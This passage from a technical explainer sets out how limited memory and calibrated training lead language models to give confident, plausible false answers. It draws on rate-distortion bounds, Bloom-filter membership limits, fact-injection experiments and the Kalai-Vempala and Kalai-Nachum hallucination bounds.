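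The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is almost the same for the exact and lossy codes, so it gives little basis for choosing between them. With no memory, the 500 answers have a total surprisal of 1,661 bits. The exact code reduces this by 3.32 bits for each of 48 facts, and the lossy code reduces it by 0.32 bits for each of 500, provided it gives every reply its true 35% probability. Both reductions total about 160 bits.

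Some codes between the lossy and exact ones score higher than either. At the break-even penalty, the lossy and exact codes each score about 48 points over the 500 questions. A code that stores 217 facts with half of them wrong, and abstains on the other 283, scores about 67. When a wrong answer loses a full point, the best mixture stores only 63 facts, gets about 6 of them wrong, and scores about 50. So with a moderate penalty, the best code still makes some compression errors, but far fewer.

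The break-even penalty also depends on how many answers are possible. With 500 dates of birth from an 80-year range and enough memory to store 48 of them exactly, the best lossy code gets only about 13% right, because partial information about a date seldom leads to the right day. The exact code scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04. For facts like these, storing some answers exactly and abstaining on the rest loses very little accuracy.

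### Do language models overload in this way?

Wang and colleagues looked for compression errors in language models by teaching them invented facts. Each fact linked a randomly generated name to a digit from 0 to 9, so a random guess is wrong 90% of the time. To teach the facts, they trained LoRA adapters of different *ranks*. Doubling the rank doubles the number of trainable weights. The table gives the share of wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to direct questions about facts in its training data:

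| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Error rates rose as the number of facts grew, and a higher rank delayed the rise. Two larger Qwen3 models and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model followed the same pattern at rank 16, getting 29% to 43% wrong with 8,192 facts and 82% to 86% wrong with 28,672.

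The DeepSeek model also answered questions about names it had never seen. It got 89% to 90% of these wrong at every load, as expected from guessing. This coverage error stayed constant while the error on seen facts rose from 3.5% to 84.6%, so the experiment separates the two kinds of error.

Rewording the questions raised the DeepSeek model's error rate. With 512 facts, the smallest load, the model could answer nearly all the direct questions, but it got 15.2% of paraphrased questions wrong and 19.4% of those that expressed the relation in a different way. Most of these extra errors must therefore come from retrieval rather than missing storage. With 8,192 facts, the error rate was 33.4% for direct questions, 57.1% for paraphrased questions and 62.6% for those that expressed the relation differently.

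#### The adapters did worse than a full memory has to

At rank 16, Qwen3-8B gave about 5,060 right answers after training on 8,192 facts, but only about 3,960 after training on 28,672. Guessing alone would have produced about 2,870 of those 3,960. The total also fell in the other three models. An ideal compressor with a fixed memory would never lose right answers when given more facts, so the theorem's limit can't be the whole explanation.

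It isn't even clear that the adapters were full. The labels of 28,672 facts contain only about 95,000 bits, while Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits. Wang and colleagues adapted only some of the attention matrices, which store less per parameter than the feed-forward layers. But even the more than fourfold difference that Tan and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-0.5B is far too small to close that gap.

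Short training may explain more of the errors. Each fact appeared 16 or 20 times, in two sentence templates over eight or ten passes. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even 100 exposures gave only about half the capacity of 1,000. A higher rank might help an adapter learn faster as well as hold more, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

Facts may also interfere with one another. Tan and colleagues sometimes measured no storage at all when they trained an adapter on several times more random data than it could hold, although their measure misses sequences that an adapter has learned only in part. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) studies a much simpler memory, a single d × d matrix that must match each of *p* input vectors to its own output vector. A large matrix reaches capacity when *p* log *p* equals d²/2. Around that point, the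 accuracy of trained matrices fell abruptly from perfect recall to many errors, a drop that the ideal rate-distortion curve does not have.

Wang and colleagues warn that rank is only a proxy for bits. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that a higher rank lets an adapter take in more knowledge before it saturates, but that lower ranks can be more efficient per parameter. Tan and colleagues found that higher ranks were more efficient on random sequences, with capacity rising from 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. Quadrupling the rank therefore doesn't necessarily quadruple B. The facts were also synthetic, with ten possible answers and no connection to anything else the model knew. The experiments show that models can get seen facts wrong when there are too many of them, but they don't test the numerical bound.

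### One stored fact can answer many questions

The bound depends on the number of independent facts, which can be much smaller than the number of questions. Some answers follow from stored facts, as in the example of Bach and Mozart. Wang and colleagues represent this with base facts, each of which determines the answers to *c* questions through known rules. With 160 bits, 250 base facts and *c* = 10, the model covers 2,500 of the 5,000 questions, and the minimum error is 71.6%, compared with 88.2% for 250 unrelated facts. But one wrong base fact makes all ten of its answers wrong.

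The rules take up no memory in this calculation, but in a real model they use some of the available memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also shows this.

Structure helped in the fact-injection experiments, though less than the ideal calculation suggests. The error was 9.1% for 8,192 questions based on 820 facts, compared with 44.7% for 8,192 independent facts. It was 56.3% for 28,672 questions based on 2,868 facts. If only the base facts took up memory, that error should have been well below the 44.7% for 8,192 independent facts.

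Patterns in a set of facts save memory only when the learner finds and uses them. In *Specification Oracles*, Cull and McCarthy (2026) trained adapters on invented worlds, each with 596 facts about rooms, regions and factions. In some worlds the facts followed patterns, such as one building material for a whole region, and in others they were random. In a test with three random seeds, Qwen2.5-7B was 18.5 percentage points more accurate on the patterned worlds, averaged over adapter sizes. The gain was smaller where the model had to combine several rules. When the model wrote text notes instead of training an adapter, the patterns raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Its notes listed facts one by one, even when a whole region shared the same value.

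Training doesn't always find the overlap between facts that would save memory. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models on a real table of company data. The models saved memory on closely related entries about the same company, such as its type and its type code. But learning to go from a company to its registration number and back took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The models also saved no memory on the difference between two companies' longitudes, even though it can be calculated from the two longitudes.

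Transformers may also have to store some facts twice because of their design. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to look up the mother and then her boss. The computation passes through the layers only once, so a fact needed for the second step must be available in a later layer than a fact needed for the first. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how much small transformers could learn from such questions. The results best fitted two copies of each fact, though one copy seemed to be enough when the models wrote out the intermediate answer first. Two copies still use far less memory than storing every two-step answer separately. The invented people in these tests had 17 kinds of relation to one another, so storing all those answers would take about 17 times as much memory as storing the single facts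 once.

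## Why would a full memory accept false claims instead of forgetting true ones?

In the 160-bit example, the exact code could abstain safely because it had a list of the questions it had seen, and that list didn't count toward its memory. A language model has to keep that information in its weights. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether an item is on a list *membership testing*, and they worked out how much memory it requires long before anyone applied it to language models.

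### A compact list that sometimes admits strangers

The Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, tests whether a name is on a list without storing the names. It uses hash functions, which turn a text into a random-looking number that is always the same for that text. Suppose the list has 1,000 names and the filter is a row of 4,330 bits, all 0 at first. For each name, three hash functions pick three positions, and the filter sets the bits there to 1. When checking a name later, the filter accepts it only if the bits at that name's three positions are all 1.

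A name on the list always passes, so the filter's *false-negative rate*, the share of true claims it rejects, is zero. Once all 1,000 names are in, about half the bits are 1, so a name that isn't on the list has about a ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, chance of passing. This is the filter's *false-positive rate*, the share of false claims it accepts.

Bloom's design uses about 1.44 times the minimum possible memory, so a better design could save at most about 30%. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) gives a short proof of this minimum, which Carter and colleagues found in 1978. Each possible state of the memory accepts a fixed set of names. If there are a billion possible names and a state accepts one in eight of them, the chance that it accepts every name on a random list of 1,000 is about (1/8)^1000. The memory therefore needs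 about 8^1000 states to cover every possible list, which takes 3,000 bits. In general, a memory that accepts a share ε of strangers needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per name on the list, however long the names are.

Each extra bit per name therefore halves the false-positive rate at best.

### What does it cost to recognize a stored question?

A *retrieval structure* returns an answer for each name on a list, again without storing the names. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh's example is a list of first names, each marked as a girl's or a boy's. Slightly more than one bit per name is enough. The structure assigns each name a few positions in a table and combines the entries there by a fixed rule. Building the table means solving a system of equations so that the result is right for every name on the list. But every other string also has positions in the table, so looking up "xqzvb" returns "girl" or "boy",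 with no sign that the string was never on the list. *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (2021) describes a later design that also leaves out the names.

The memory can reject names it never stored only if each entry has room for a check code computed from the name. The entries looked up for an unstored name combine into an essentially random code, which seldom matches that name's check code.

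This example is the report's own. Rejecting 99% of unknown questions takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per stored fact. An answer with ten possibilities takes only 3.3 bits, so recognizing the question takes twice as many bits as storing the answer. The 160 bits that held 48 exact answers when the list of stored questions took up no memory now hold about 16. The remaining 1% of unknown questions still get an answer, and it looks the same as a stored one.

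### Why false claims end up with the same score as facts

Guo and Li apply this reasoning to a model that scores claims. They start with a large set of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a birth date. A small random subset are facts, and the rest are false. After training on all the facts, the model gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact.

Because almost all the claims are false, a model with no information about the facts would score them just like the false claims. It takes memory to make the facts stand out. Guo and Li prove that when facts are numerous but make up a vanishing share of all claims,

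bits per fact ≥ KL(scores on facts ‖ scores on false claims),

and that the best possible model reaches this limit. The KL divergence here is the extra cost of describing the facts' scores in a code designed for the scores of false claims. Suppose every fact gets a high score, and so does one false claim in eight. In a code designed for false claims, "high" takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For the facts, "high" is certain and should take none. The divergence is therefore 3 bits, the same as the limit for a filter.

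The best pattern of scores depends on how the loss penalizes errors. Guo and Li use log-loss, which is −ln *x* for a fact with score *x* and −ln(1 − *x*) for a false claim. For any given average loss on facts and on false claims, they prove that exactly one pattern needs the least memory. In that pattern, all the facts get the same score, most false claims get 0, and the rest get the same score as the facts. With *b* bits per fact, the share of false claims that get the facts' score is 2^−*b*.

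Forgetting some facts can increase log-loss more than accepting some false claims. Suppose a model has 2 bits of memory per fact and is tested on equal numbers of facts and false claims. The best model assigns a probability of 0.8 to every fact and to a quarter of the false claims, and 0 to the other false claims. Its average loss is 0.31 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns 0.5 to every claim.

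Now suppose the model forgets half the facts and uses the freed memory to screen claims more strictly, so that only 1.6% of false claims pass. It can't distinguish the forgotten facts from the false claims it rejects. If it scored all the rejected claims at 0, its loss on the forgotten facts would be infinite. The best score it can give them all is 0.34, which raises the average loss to 0.51.

#### A birthday question at 10 bits per fact

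This example is also the report's own. With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one false claim in 1,024. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If the model accepts each of them independently, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1023/1024)^364, or about 30%. A small false-positive rate for single claims can therefore produce errors on a large share of questions.

#### The weight given to facts matters

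How confident the shared score is depends on how training weights the errors. If the average loss on facts counts λ times as much as the average loss on false claims, the theorem implies a shared score of λ/(λ + 2^−*b*), where *b* is the number of bits per fact. At 2 bits per fact and λ = 1, the score is 0.8. If only one claim in a million is true and the loss counts every claim once, λ is about a millionth and the score falls to 0.000004. The score still can't distinguish facts from accepted false claims, but it is no longer confident.

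Forgetting is also no longer heavily penalized when facts are rare enough and every claim has equal weight. Any pattern of errors that makes full use of the memory then has nearly the same loss, as the exact and lossy codes did in the 160-bit example. Guo and Li's explanation of confident hallucinations therefore applies to training that gives facts far more weight than their share of all plausible claims.

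### What can a threshold do?

Suppose a developer wants fewer false claims and makes the model accept only claims above a certain score. The model's decisions are now just yes or no, and only two numbers matter: the share *a* of facts it accepts, called *recall*, and the false-positive rate β. Guo and Li prove that the memory per fact must be at least

*a* log₂(*a*/β) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − β)).

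Xu and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, turn this trade-off into a direct bound on false positives. Converted from nats to bits, it is

β ≥ 2^(−(*b* + h(*a*))/*a*),

where h is the yes-or-no entropy from the rate-distortion function. The table gives the lowest possible false-positive rates when facts are extremely rare:

| Facts accepted | False claims accepted, 2 bits per fact | False claims accepted, 10 bits per fact |
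|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | 15% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1 in 4.2 million |

Forgetting is therefore very effective at reducing false claims. Dropping half the facts doubles the memory available for each remaining fact. It also saves another bit per original fact, because the code can drop whichever facts are hardest to fit. Guo and Li construct a filter that reaches these limits, but finding the right table would take too long in practice.

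Applying a threshold to an already trained model may not get these benefits. If the model has the pattern that is best for log-loss, all its facts have the same score as the false claims it accepts, so any threshold keeps them all or removes them all. The developer could reject half of the accepted claims at random, but at 2 bits per fact this would lower the false-positive rate only from 25% to 12.5%. Reaching 1.6% would require training the model differently so that it uses its memory differently.

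When scores vary more, raising the threshold removes false claims but also removes true ones. No threshold can lower both error rates or get below the limit set by the available memory. The data-processing inequality extends this limit to a model that checks its own answer in several steps and to a detector that reads the model's internal activations, unless they use an outside source such as a search engine.

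#### Zero false claims is expensive, but not always impossible

Guo and Li conclude that a model can't eliminate false positives in an unlimited universe of claims unless it rejects everything or has unlimited memory. In a finite universe, finite memory is enough. If one claim in a million is true, a complete list of the facts takes about 21.4 bits per fact. With only 10 bits per fact, a model could list about 44% of the facts and reject every other claim.

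The model that keeps every fact at 10 bits accepts one in every 1,024 false claims, which here means about 977 false claims for each true one. For many uses, the shorter exact list would therefore be better.

### Do trained models show this pattern?

Guo and Li trained small two-layer transformers to recognize 15,145 "facts", each a random string of 15 letters. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings as false claims. After 30,000 passes through the facts, Guo and Li compared the models' scores on the facts with their scores on 200,000 other random strings.

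As the theorem predicts, most of the other strings scored low, but some scored as high as the facts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the observed losses. In one run with equal weights, it was 1.81 bits per fact, and the minimum was 1.61. At that minimum, about a third of false claims score as high as the facts, so these small models were far from reliable.

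The 12% compares two numbers that both come from the models' scores. It shows that the pattern of errors is close to the one that requires the least information, but it doesn't measure how much information the weights contain, which could be more.

The models also departed from the theory in some ways. When facts had little weight in the loss, both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at two points, which Guo and Li attribute to the architecture. Giving facts more weight raised recall, but it sharply increased the number of false claims accepted and reduced the information stored per fact. Guo and Li therefore suggest that training should emphasize rejecting false claims. The training weights seem to affect how much of its memory a model uses for facts, so changing them does more than move the model along a fixed trade-off.

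A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit IDs or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and a valid final check digit, so the model couldn't reject them by their format. In 12 runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum.

Pretraining helped the model learn faster, but the results for real ISBNs were no closer to the limit than those for random IDs. This would be expected if general knowledge of books is little help in predicting which ISBNs are on a list. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth as much as the small transformers. One ISBN run reached about 3.4 bits per fact. Even if the model used those bits perfectly, it would still accept about 9% of false ISBNs.

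### How well do the assumptions fit a chatbot?

Real training data leaves out many true facts, so a claim that a model has never seen may still be true. Guo and Li exclude errors from such gaps by assuming a closed world, where the model has seen every fact and may reject everything else. Other proofs derive hallucination from calibration and from facts missing in the data, but here false positives remain even though no facts are missing, as long as memory is limited. In the real world, missing facts cause additional errors.

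#### Facts may not be rare enough

Xu and colleagues use a birthday, with one true date among 365, to illustrate how rare facts are among plausible claims. At 10 bits per fact, one in 365 isn't rare enough. Their bound for a finite share *p* of true claims, when the model accepts every fact, is

*p* + (1 − *p*)β ≥ 2^−*b*.

If all the claims concern people whose birthdays the model has stored, *p* is 1/365, which is more than 1/1,024. The bound then allows a false-positive rate of zero, as expected, because storing one of 365 dates exactly takes only 8.5 bits. The 30% chance in the birthday example assumes that most claims are about people the model has no record of, and that the model doesn't use the fact that everyone has exactly one birthday.

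A model could spend 8.5 of its 10 bits per person on the date and the remaining 1.5 on recognizing the person. It would answer correctly for everyone it had stored, but it would give a false birthday to about 36% of strangers. All its errors would then be about strangers, and those errors would be no rarer than before, because it would still accept, on average, one in 1,024 of the strangers' possible dates.

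Guo and Li also tested a denser set of facts, in which 30% of all claims were true. The pattern of scores still looked much as predicted, but the divergence was 40% to 45% above the minimum.

#### Many false claims break a pattern

A model can reject a birthday on 31 February without having stored anything about the person. The share 2^−*b* applies only to false claims that no general rule excludes. *Learned Bloom filters* save memory by putting a classifier trained to pick up such rules in front of an ordinary filter. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) found that, on data from Google's transparency report, two versions needed 36% and 41% less memory than a standard filter at a false-positive rate of 1%.

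The saving comes without a Bloom filter's usual guarantee about its error rate. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) points out that the rate now depends on which questions people ask. A test using implausible claims would underestimate how often the filter accepts convincing false ones. Testing a chatbot on obviously false claims could mislead in the same way.

#### A wasteful model can have more useful scores

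A model's memory limits how low its error rates can be, however well it is trained. But Guo and Li's result that facts and some false claims share exactly the same score holds only for models at or near the optimum. A less efficient model may give the false claims it accepts somewhat lower scores than most of its facts, so a threshold could remove many of those claims. It would still make at least as many errors as an optimal model with the same memory that was designed to accept the same share of facts.

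#### Chatbots usually answer questions instead of judging claims

The theorem fits a question such as "Was she born on 4 May?" better than "When was she born?", which requires the model to choose one date. If the model in the birthday example picks at random from the dates it accepts for each person, it names the right date for about 84% of the people it has stored, even though it accepts at least one wrong date for 30% of them.

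Asking an open question also reveals some of the confusion, because the probabilities of all possible dates must add up to 1. Two accepted dates can't both get 0.8, and if the model splits the probability equally between them, its lower confidence is a warning. But about a quarter of strangers would have exactly one accepted date, which would get all the probability and look just like a stored birthday.

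Ordinary pretraining also doesn't use a balanced set of true and false claims. It penalizes a false answer only because that answer takes probability away from the right one. The theorem for yes-or-no decisions applies however a model was trained, but the log-loss theorem doesn't describe the pretraining objective.

### How learning rules can lead to more false claims

Xu and colleagues extend the analysis to a world in which some facts follow from others by rules, and the model sees only some of them in training. They split the information that the weights hold about the training data into three parts:

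total information = rules + unstructured facts + *excess memorization*.

Excess memorization is a record of which examples were in the training data. A model that has learned the rules and the underlying facts can derive the same conclusions whether or not they appeared in training, so remembering which ones did takes up memory without helping to separate true claims from false ones. Xu and colleagues also prove that a gap between a model's performance on training examples and on new ones implies a minimum amount of such memorization.

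If a model recalls every true fact, the memory left over after storing the rules limits how well it can reject false versions of the unstructured facts. For example, a budget of a million bits for 100,000 such facts allows 10 bits each, and a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 1,024. If the rules take up 300,000 of those bits, 7 bits per fact remain, and the lowest possible rate rises to 1 in 128. A model can therefore learn the rules well, do equally well on old and new examples, and still accept many false claims about unstructured facts.

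To test this, Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on facts written as three tokens (an entity, a relation and another entity). Some facts followed from others. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The models learned to predict the next token, so this experiment is closer to ordinary language-model training than Guo and Li's. Xu and colleagues scored each claim by the probability the model gave to its last token.

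For each model, Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score of any true fact, so that recall was perfect. They counted how many false versions of the unstructured facts scored at least as high. The models had to learn 16, 256 or 6,400 rules, with the same number of training facts in each case. Models that learned 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size that learned fewer. In a separate test, they varied the share of derivable facts in the training data. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest false claims at intermediate shares, so more examples of the rules didn't always help.

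Xu and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, because they didn't measure how many bits went to rules and how many to facts. Their count also depends heavily on the worst-learned fact, because one true fact with a very low score can let in many false claims.

Large enough models accepted no false claims, which is consistent with the theory because the universe of claims was finite. Each of the 24,704 unstructured facts had one right answer among 32,768 entities, which takes 15 bits to store. Storing all of them takes about 370,000 bits, and a model with 18.4 million parameters could hold about 37 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

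## Why are the false answers plausible?

A memory limit explains why a model gets facts wrong, but not why its wrong answers are plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each wrong answer was a real date in the requested format, so the model had learned the form of a birthday without learning Kalai's.

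Training a model to match text leads it to give plausible false answers. Suppose a model has no information about a person's home town, but 50% of similar people in its training text come from Leeds, 30% from York and 20% from Hull. Its expected cross-entropy is lowest, at 1.49 bits, when it gives the cities those probabilities. If it gave Leeds a probability of 1, its loss would be infinite on the first person from York.

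The model can turn these probabilities into an answer in two ways. If it always gives the most common city, it is wrong 50% of the time. If it *samples*, picking each city with its assigned probability, it is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38) and wrong 62% of the time. No single answer looks odd under either method. Sampling makes more errors, but a long list of its answers looks like the real population, whereas the first method produces a list in which everyone comes from Leeds.

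With right-or-wrong scoring, sampling makes at most twice as many errors as always giving the most common answer. When all the answers are equally likely, as with birthdays, sampling makes no additional errors.

### The price of realism

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added realism to rate-distortion theory. They had image compression in mind, where a decoder that minimizes the average error often produces a blur that no camera would. Their *rate-distortion-perception function* is

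R(D, P) = the smallest I(X; X̂) with average distortion at most D and d(p_X, p_X̂) at most P.

X is the original, X̂ is the reconstruction, and I is the mutual information between them. The new part, *d*, measures how far the distribution of reconstructions is from the distribution of originals. If P is 0, the two distributions are identical, so nobody could tell from a reconstruction alone that it wasn't an original. With no limit on *d*, the function reduces to Shannon's.

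The main theorem has three parts. Loosening the limits on distortion or realism never raises the required rate. The rate is a convex function of those limits if *d* is convex in its second argument, as most common measures are. At some level of distortion, perfect realism requires extra bits or extra errors, unless every possible output is equally far from the originals on average.

For example, suppose 10% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes". A decoder with no memory of the answers can always answer "no" and be wrong 10% of the time. A realistic decoder has to answer "yes" 10% of the time, and without memory it can only pick those questions at random, so it is wrong 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. More memory narrows this gap, which disappears when there are enough bits to store every answer exactly.

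The theorem's exception covers facts whose possible answers are equally likely and are scored only as right or wrong. Every guess at an unknown birthday is equally likely to be wrong, and the best lossy code for such facts already gives each answer equally often. The lossy code in the 160-bit example was therefore perfectly realistic without using more bits or making more errors, even though 65% of its answers were wrong.

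For squared error, Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism at most doubles the distortion at a given rate. A decoder that samples from the originals consistent with the stored bits illustrates why. The true original and the sample each differ from the average of those possibilities by the same variance, and the two differences are independent, so the variances add up to twice the distortion of outputting the average.

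Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, show that the error added by requiring realistic output depends on what has to look realistic. With one bit per value for data from a bell curve of variance 1, the lowest possible squared error is 0.25. If each reconstructed value must have the right distribution, their formula gives 0.268. If the whole sequence must have the right distribution and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, it gives 0.5, twice the error without a realism requirement.

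### Invented details in restored images

Software that restores blurred or incomplete pictures has a similar problem. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, trace its hallucinations to the fact that many different originals can fit the same degraded picture. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the reconstruction error, converted to a scale like that of variance. No method can reduce this below the uncertainty that the degraded picture leaves about the original, and they prove that perfectly realistic results have at least twice that minimum. In their tests on filling in missing parts of pictures, the algorithms with more realistic output also hallucinated more.

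Cohen and colleagues require realism for each measurement separately, whereas Blau and Michaeli compare the full set of reconstructions with the full set of originals. Cohen and colleagues' condition is stricter and closer to language-model training, which matches the distribution of continuations for each context.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines a hallucination in a restored image as meaningful content that the measurement doesn't support, so blur and missing texture don't count. Some hallucinations look wrong in the image itself, while others look reasonable until someone compares them with the original. In text, the counterpart of blur would be a vague answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. People seldom state birthdays that way, so a model that matches their writing will seldom do so either.

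A decoder that receives no bits could in theory still produce perfectly natural pictures that have nothing to do with the original. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) describes this limit but reports that existing systems fail to reach it. Below their usual operating range, they deformed objects into implausible shapes. A decoder that lacks information therefore makes plausible errors only if it has a good model of what is typical. Systems that have one can make serious errors with no visible sign, and *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) notes that they invent large-scale structures at extremely low bit rates.

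#### Where this is only an analogy

These theorems don't give an error rate for a chatbot. The factor of two in Blau and Michaeli's theorem applies to squared error, which suits a pixel that can be slightly too dark but not a birthday, which is either right or wrong. The theorems also include realism as a separate condition, whereas in pretraining the pressure to match typical text comes from the loss itself.

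Restoration software also has a measurement of the picture it is restoring, so it can partly check its output. *HalluGen* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of invented features. Software can detect those that contradict the measurement, but exposing those consistent with it takes the original picture or expert knowledge. A question about someone's birthday usually contains no information about the date, so a model that answers from its weights has nothing comparable to check its answer against.

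Some restoration methods let users trade realism for accuracy, and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) recommends low-distortion settings when fidelity is critical. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to give the most probable answer instead of sampling. In the home-town example, that cuts errors from 62% to 50%, but the remaining errors are just as plausible.

### What the training data cannot teach

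A model lacks some facts because no training document stated them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how many hallucinations this causes under ideal conditions. They assume that the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, the documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and the model has unlimited memory. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, so nothing in the training data shows which unseen claims are true.

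A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how much the training data missed by counting the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a million documents each state one fact, and 200,000 of them state a fact found in no other document. If you remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the remaining documents states its fact. The next document from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that the model has never seen.

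A model could avoid hallucinating by repeating only facts from its training data. But it would then give no probability to unseen facts, which make up 20% of what the source produces. Kalai and Vempala count this as *miscalibration*. They group claims by the probability that the model generates them, and call the model calibrated if each group's share of its output equals that group's share of real text. At least about 20% of a calibrated model's output has to be unseen claims. The training data doesn't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that output is hallucinated.

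If the unseen claims are all equally likely to be true, then with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where *n* is the number of training documents. Suppose there are a million documents, a once-only share of 20%, a miscalibration of 5% and a million falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms come to 0.7%, so the model hallucinates in at least 14.3% of its output.

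The formula gives no useful information about birthdays, because with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. "Fact" also has a narrow meaning in this theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a claim counts as a fact if the source of the documents can produce it, so a true statement that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

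The bound uses the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how much is missing from that data. It doesn't imply that a model gets the once-only facts wrong, and a model with enough memory could learn all of them. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher, since a nearly calibrated model need not hallucinate more often than the estimate.

### From writing answers to judging them

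Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derive a more general bound by turning a model that generates text into one that evaluates it. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Suppose a source mentions 1,000 people equally often, each time with the right birthday. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It also mentions all 1,000 people equally often, but for the other 200 it picks a date at random. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors.

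1. **Set up a test.** Half of the test items are valid statements from the source, and the other half are errors chosen at random. The task is to say which are valid.
2. **Use the model as the judge.** It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is more than 1 in 364,000, or one divided by the number of possible errors. The 800 learned birthdays have a probability of 1 in 1,000 each and pass. Every statement about the other 200 people has a probability of 1 in 365,000 and fails.
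3. **Count the wrong judgements.** The judge rejects 200 of the 1,000 valid statements. Since valid statements are half of the test, it misjudges 10% of all items.
4. **Convert them into writing errors.** The rejected valid statements make up 20% of the source text, twice their share of the test. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold also make up 20% of its own output. Very few of these can be valid, because there are at most 1,000 valid ones and the model writes each with a probability of no more than 1 in 364,000. The rest are errors.

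The judge in this example accepts no false statements. When a judge does accept one, the model writes it with a probability of more than 1 in 364,000, which is over twice its share of the test. Each kind of wrong judgement therefore counts double, and the general result is

writing errors ≥ 2 × wrong judgements − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the source text above it. Both are 80% in the example, so δ is zero, and the bound is 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

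Pretraining tends to make δ small. If accepted statements made up 90% of the model's output but only 80% of the source text, the model could lower its loss by scaling down all of those statements' probabilities together. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so it should be close to zero once training has converged.

They also give a version for arbitrary facts, which does cover birthdays and includes questions and "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than the once-only share minus 2/(wrong answers per question), minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, minus δ. For birthdays, with a billion examples, a once-only share of 20% and δ near zero, the error rate is at least 18.9%.

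Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model learns to say it as often as it appears in the text, but the writers used it for what they didn't know, which differs from what the model doesn't know.

### Do models hallucinate more when more facts appear once?

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year) and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

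A rise of half a point per point doesn't contradict the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. Besides missing data, short context may also cause these errors. A bigram model can join the first half of one true record to the second half of another, and Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies whose once-only shares ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower shares again led to fewer hallucinations.

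The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it becomes less calibrated. Miao and Kearns therefore repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. With a once-only share of about 28%, T5-Small hallucinated roughly 40% less, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly and hallucinations stayed high.

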